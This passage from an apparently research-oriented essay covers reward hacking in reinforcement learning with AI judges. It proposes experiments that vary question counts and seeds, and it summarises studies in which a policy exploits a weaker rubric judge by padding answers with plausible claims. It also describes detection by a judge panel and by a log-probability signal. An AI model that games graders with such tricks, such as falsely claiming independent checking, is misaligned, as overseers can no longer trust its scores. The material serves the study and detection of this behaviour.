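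A difference between training and best-of-N could come from gradient training rather than from sharing weights across questions. To separate these explanations, the experimenter could also train a fresh copy of the starting policy on each of, say, 50 questions, so that nothing learned on one question affects the others. If these copies mostly learned different hacks, but a policy trained on all 50 questions together learned a single hack, shared weights would be the likely reason. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar comparison between training on one environment and training on several.

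Best-of-n selection may be unable to reach a high win rate. If the judge rejects every ordinary answer to some questions, even a very large n won't help on those questions, while a trained policy might pass with a trick. The two methods can then be compared only up to the highest win rate that both can reach. The questions where only training succeeds are worth reading closely.

### Changing the number of questions

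Varying the number of training questions is the most direct way to test whether a trick benefits from working on many of them. The experimenter spreads a fixed total of, for example, 9,600 visits over 100, 1,000 or 9,600 questions, and keeps the starting policy, judge and learning rate the same. Each smaller set should be a random sample from the largest, because the difficulty of the questions affects how strongly training reinforces a trick.

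According to the selection account, training on more questions should make a universal hack more common, because it would face less competition from question-specific hacks, which depend on repeated visits to the same question. Accepted wrong answers on held-out questions should therefore rise further.

By contrast, the exposure account predicts that the same trick will take off first, at about the same step, in all three runs, because the formula for exposure doesn't include the number of questions.

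Both accounts predict that the universal share rises with the number of questions, so we can't tell which is right from the share alone. The table uses invented numbers to show why.

| Account | Training questions | Rise on training questions | Rise on held-out questions | Universal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100 | 40 points | 24 points | 0.60 |
| Exposure | 9,600 | 25 points | 24 points | 0.96 |
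| Selection | 100 | 40 points | 12 points | 0.30 |
| Selection | 9,600 | 32 points | 31 points | 0.97 |

In the exposure rows, the share goes up only because question-specific hacks disappear from the training questions, while the universal hack does no better than before. The rise on held-out questions distinguishes the two accounts, since it stays constant under exposure and grows under selection. It could also grow if judges simply reward plausible mistakes, but then the transplant test wouldn't find a behaviour that explains it.

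Exposure predicts which trick takes off first, not how common it eventually becomes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related calculation that predicts a behaviour's growth from its frequency before reinforcement learning and its selective advantage, which is how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of answers. This predicted changes during training more accurately than the starting frequency alone, and the report compares predicted with actual reward gains across 318 training runs. If such a forecast worked equally well with 100 and 9,600 questions, the number of questions would have no effect of its own. The selection account would gain support if the trick grew faster than forecast only in the runs with many questions. Apollo Research's framework for measuring the training pressures on a trait might serve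 the same purpose.

One run of each kind isn't enough, because chance can change which behaviour a policy learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three reward rules on three random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's chance events. A reward for partial matches and correct formatting scored highest on held-out questions in two of the seeds, while a reward for partial matches alone scored highest in the third. The third seed also ran longer, 310 steps compared with 180 and 230, so chance may not be the only cause. Still, someone who ran only one seed could easily have recommended the wrong reward.

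Rare hacks make this problem worse. Su saw a formatting hack in one of 12 runs with the same reward. At that rate, the chance of seeing the hack at least once is only 23% with three runs, and reaching 95% takes 35 runs. Planting the trick in the starting policy, as Lyu and colleagues did, requires fewer runs because the trick then becomes common in most of them. The experiment then shows how the number of questions affects a trick that the policy already uses, but not whether the policy would have discovered it unaided.

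At a small scale, the experiment needs a manageable amount of compute. Lyu and colleagues' main runs averaged 4.8 hours each on a single GPU that also ran the judge. Ten runs at each of the three question counts would take about 144 GPU hours, less than the 242 their whole study used. The result would apply to a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and at least part of the experiment would need repeating with a larger one.

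### When no answer key exists

AI judges are most useful for tasks without an answer key, where experimenters need another way to identify wrong answers. The best-developed method is to use a panel of stronger judges that takes no part in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and one AI judge decided which criteria an answer met. Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to grade answers to 300 test questions in each field.

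Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but hadn't credited at the previous one. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

The measure weights each criterion by its importance in its rubric. It probably underestimates undeserved credit, because a single vote from the panel is enough to count a credit as deserved.

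| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weaker) | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent learning showed up only in that judge's scores. The trend in this share is more reliable than its level, because some criteria gain or lose credit between checkpoints when the policy happens to word an answer differently. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise on medical questions. Results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, were consistent with the panel's judgments. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was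 still improving at the end of training.

These rates come from test questions, so whatever the policy learned carried over to new questions with new rubrics. The study has no matching figure for the training questions, so it doesn't give a universal share. Grading 300 training questions the same way, but counting answers that all three panel members reject instead of answers that are wrong, would provide one.

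The judge's mistakes offer some evidence about whether one trick was responsible. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by the type of mistake. In 36% of cases the judge credited a criterion after finding only part of what it required, in 35% it treated something unstated as though the answer had stated it, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These proportions hardly changed during training, and a new trick that exploited one particular mistake would probably have shifted them. But a single habit could cause all three mistakes, and the policies did develop one that might, as their answers grew much longer and contained more factual claims. A transplant test that adds relevant-sounding claims to other answers would show whether this habit was enough to earn the credits.

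Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that a panel can share the training judge's errors. Using three companies' models makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some of the refusals described earlier fooled a judge from outside the training run. Judges also vary in reliability on difficult cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such graders, reports that 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric criteria, where guessing would score 50%. Before relying on a panel, researchers should have experts grade a sample of the answers on which the panel and the training judge disagree.

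The panel's instructions matter as much as its members. With the stronger training judge and medical questions, panel members who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's for 86% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers for 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were about one point more complete, but nearly three points less concise and about one point worse overall. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, so the policy could score well by including a great deal. An experimenter who gave the panel only the rubrics would have missed the drop in overall quality.

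Another method needs no outside judge, though it does need the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

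Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token in an answer. Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it would with the rubric in its prompt. In all four runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weaker judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked.

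A developer can therefore use Δ as a warning to stop training, but it doesn't show what went wrong or whether one trick was involved. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't repeat any runs with a different random seed, so it is unclear how often the warning would come at the right time.

Experimenters can also make their own wrong answers. If they reverse one important fact in a good summary, they know the new version is worse even if nobody can say what a perfect summary would be. They can then estimate a suspected trick's hack gain by adding it to many such answers, though planted errors may be easier to notice than those a policy makes naturally. Some tricks can be tested on answers of any quality. For example, a false claim that an answer was independently checked doesn't improve the answer, so any extra approval the claim earns is undeserved.
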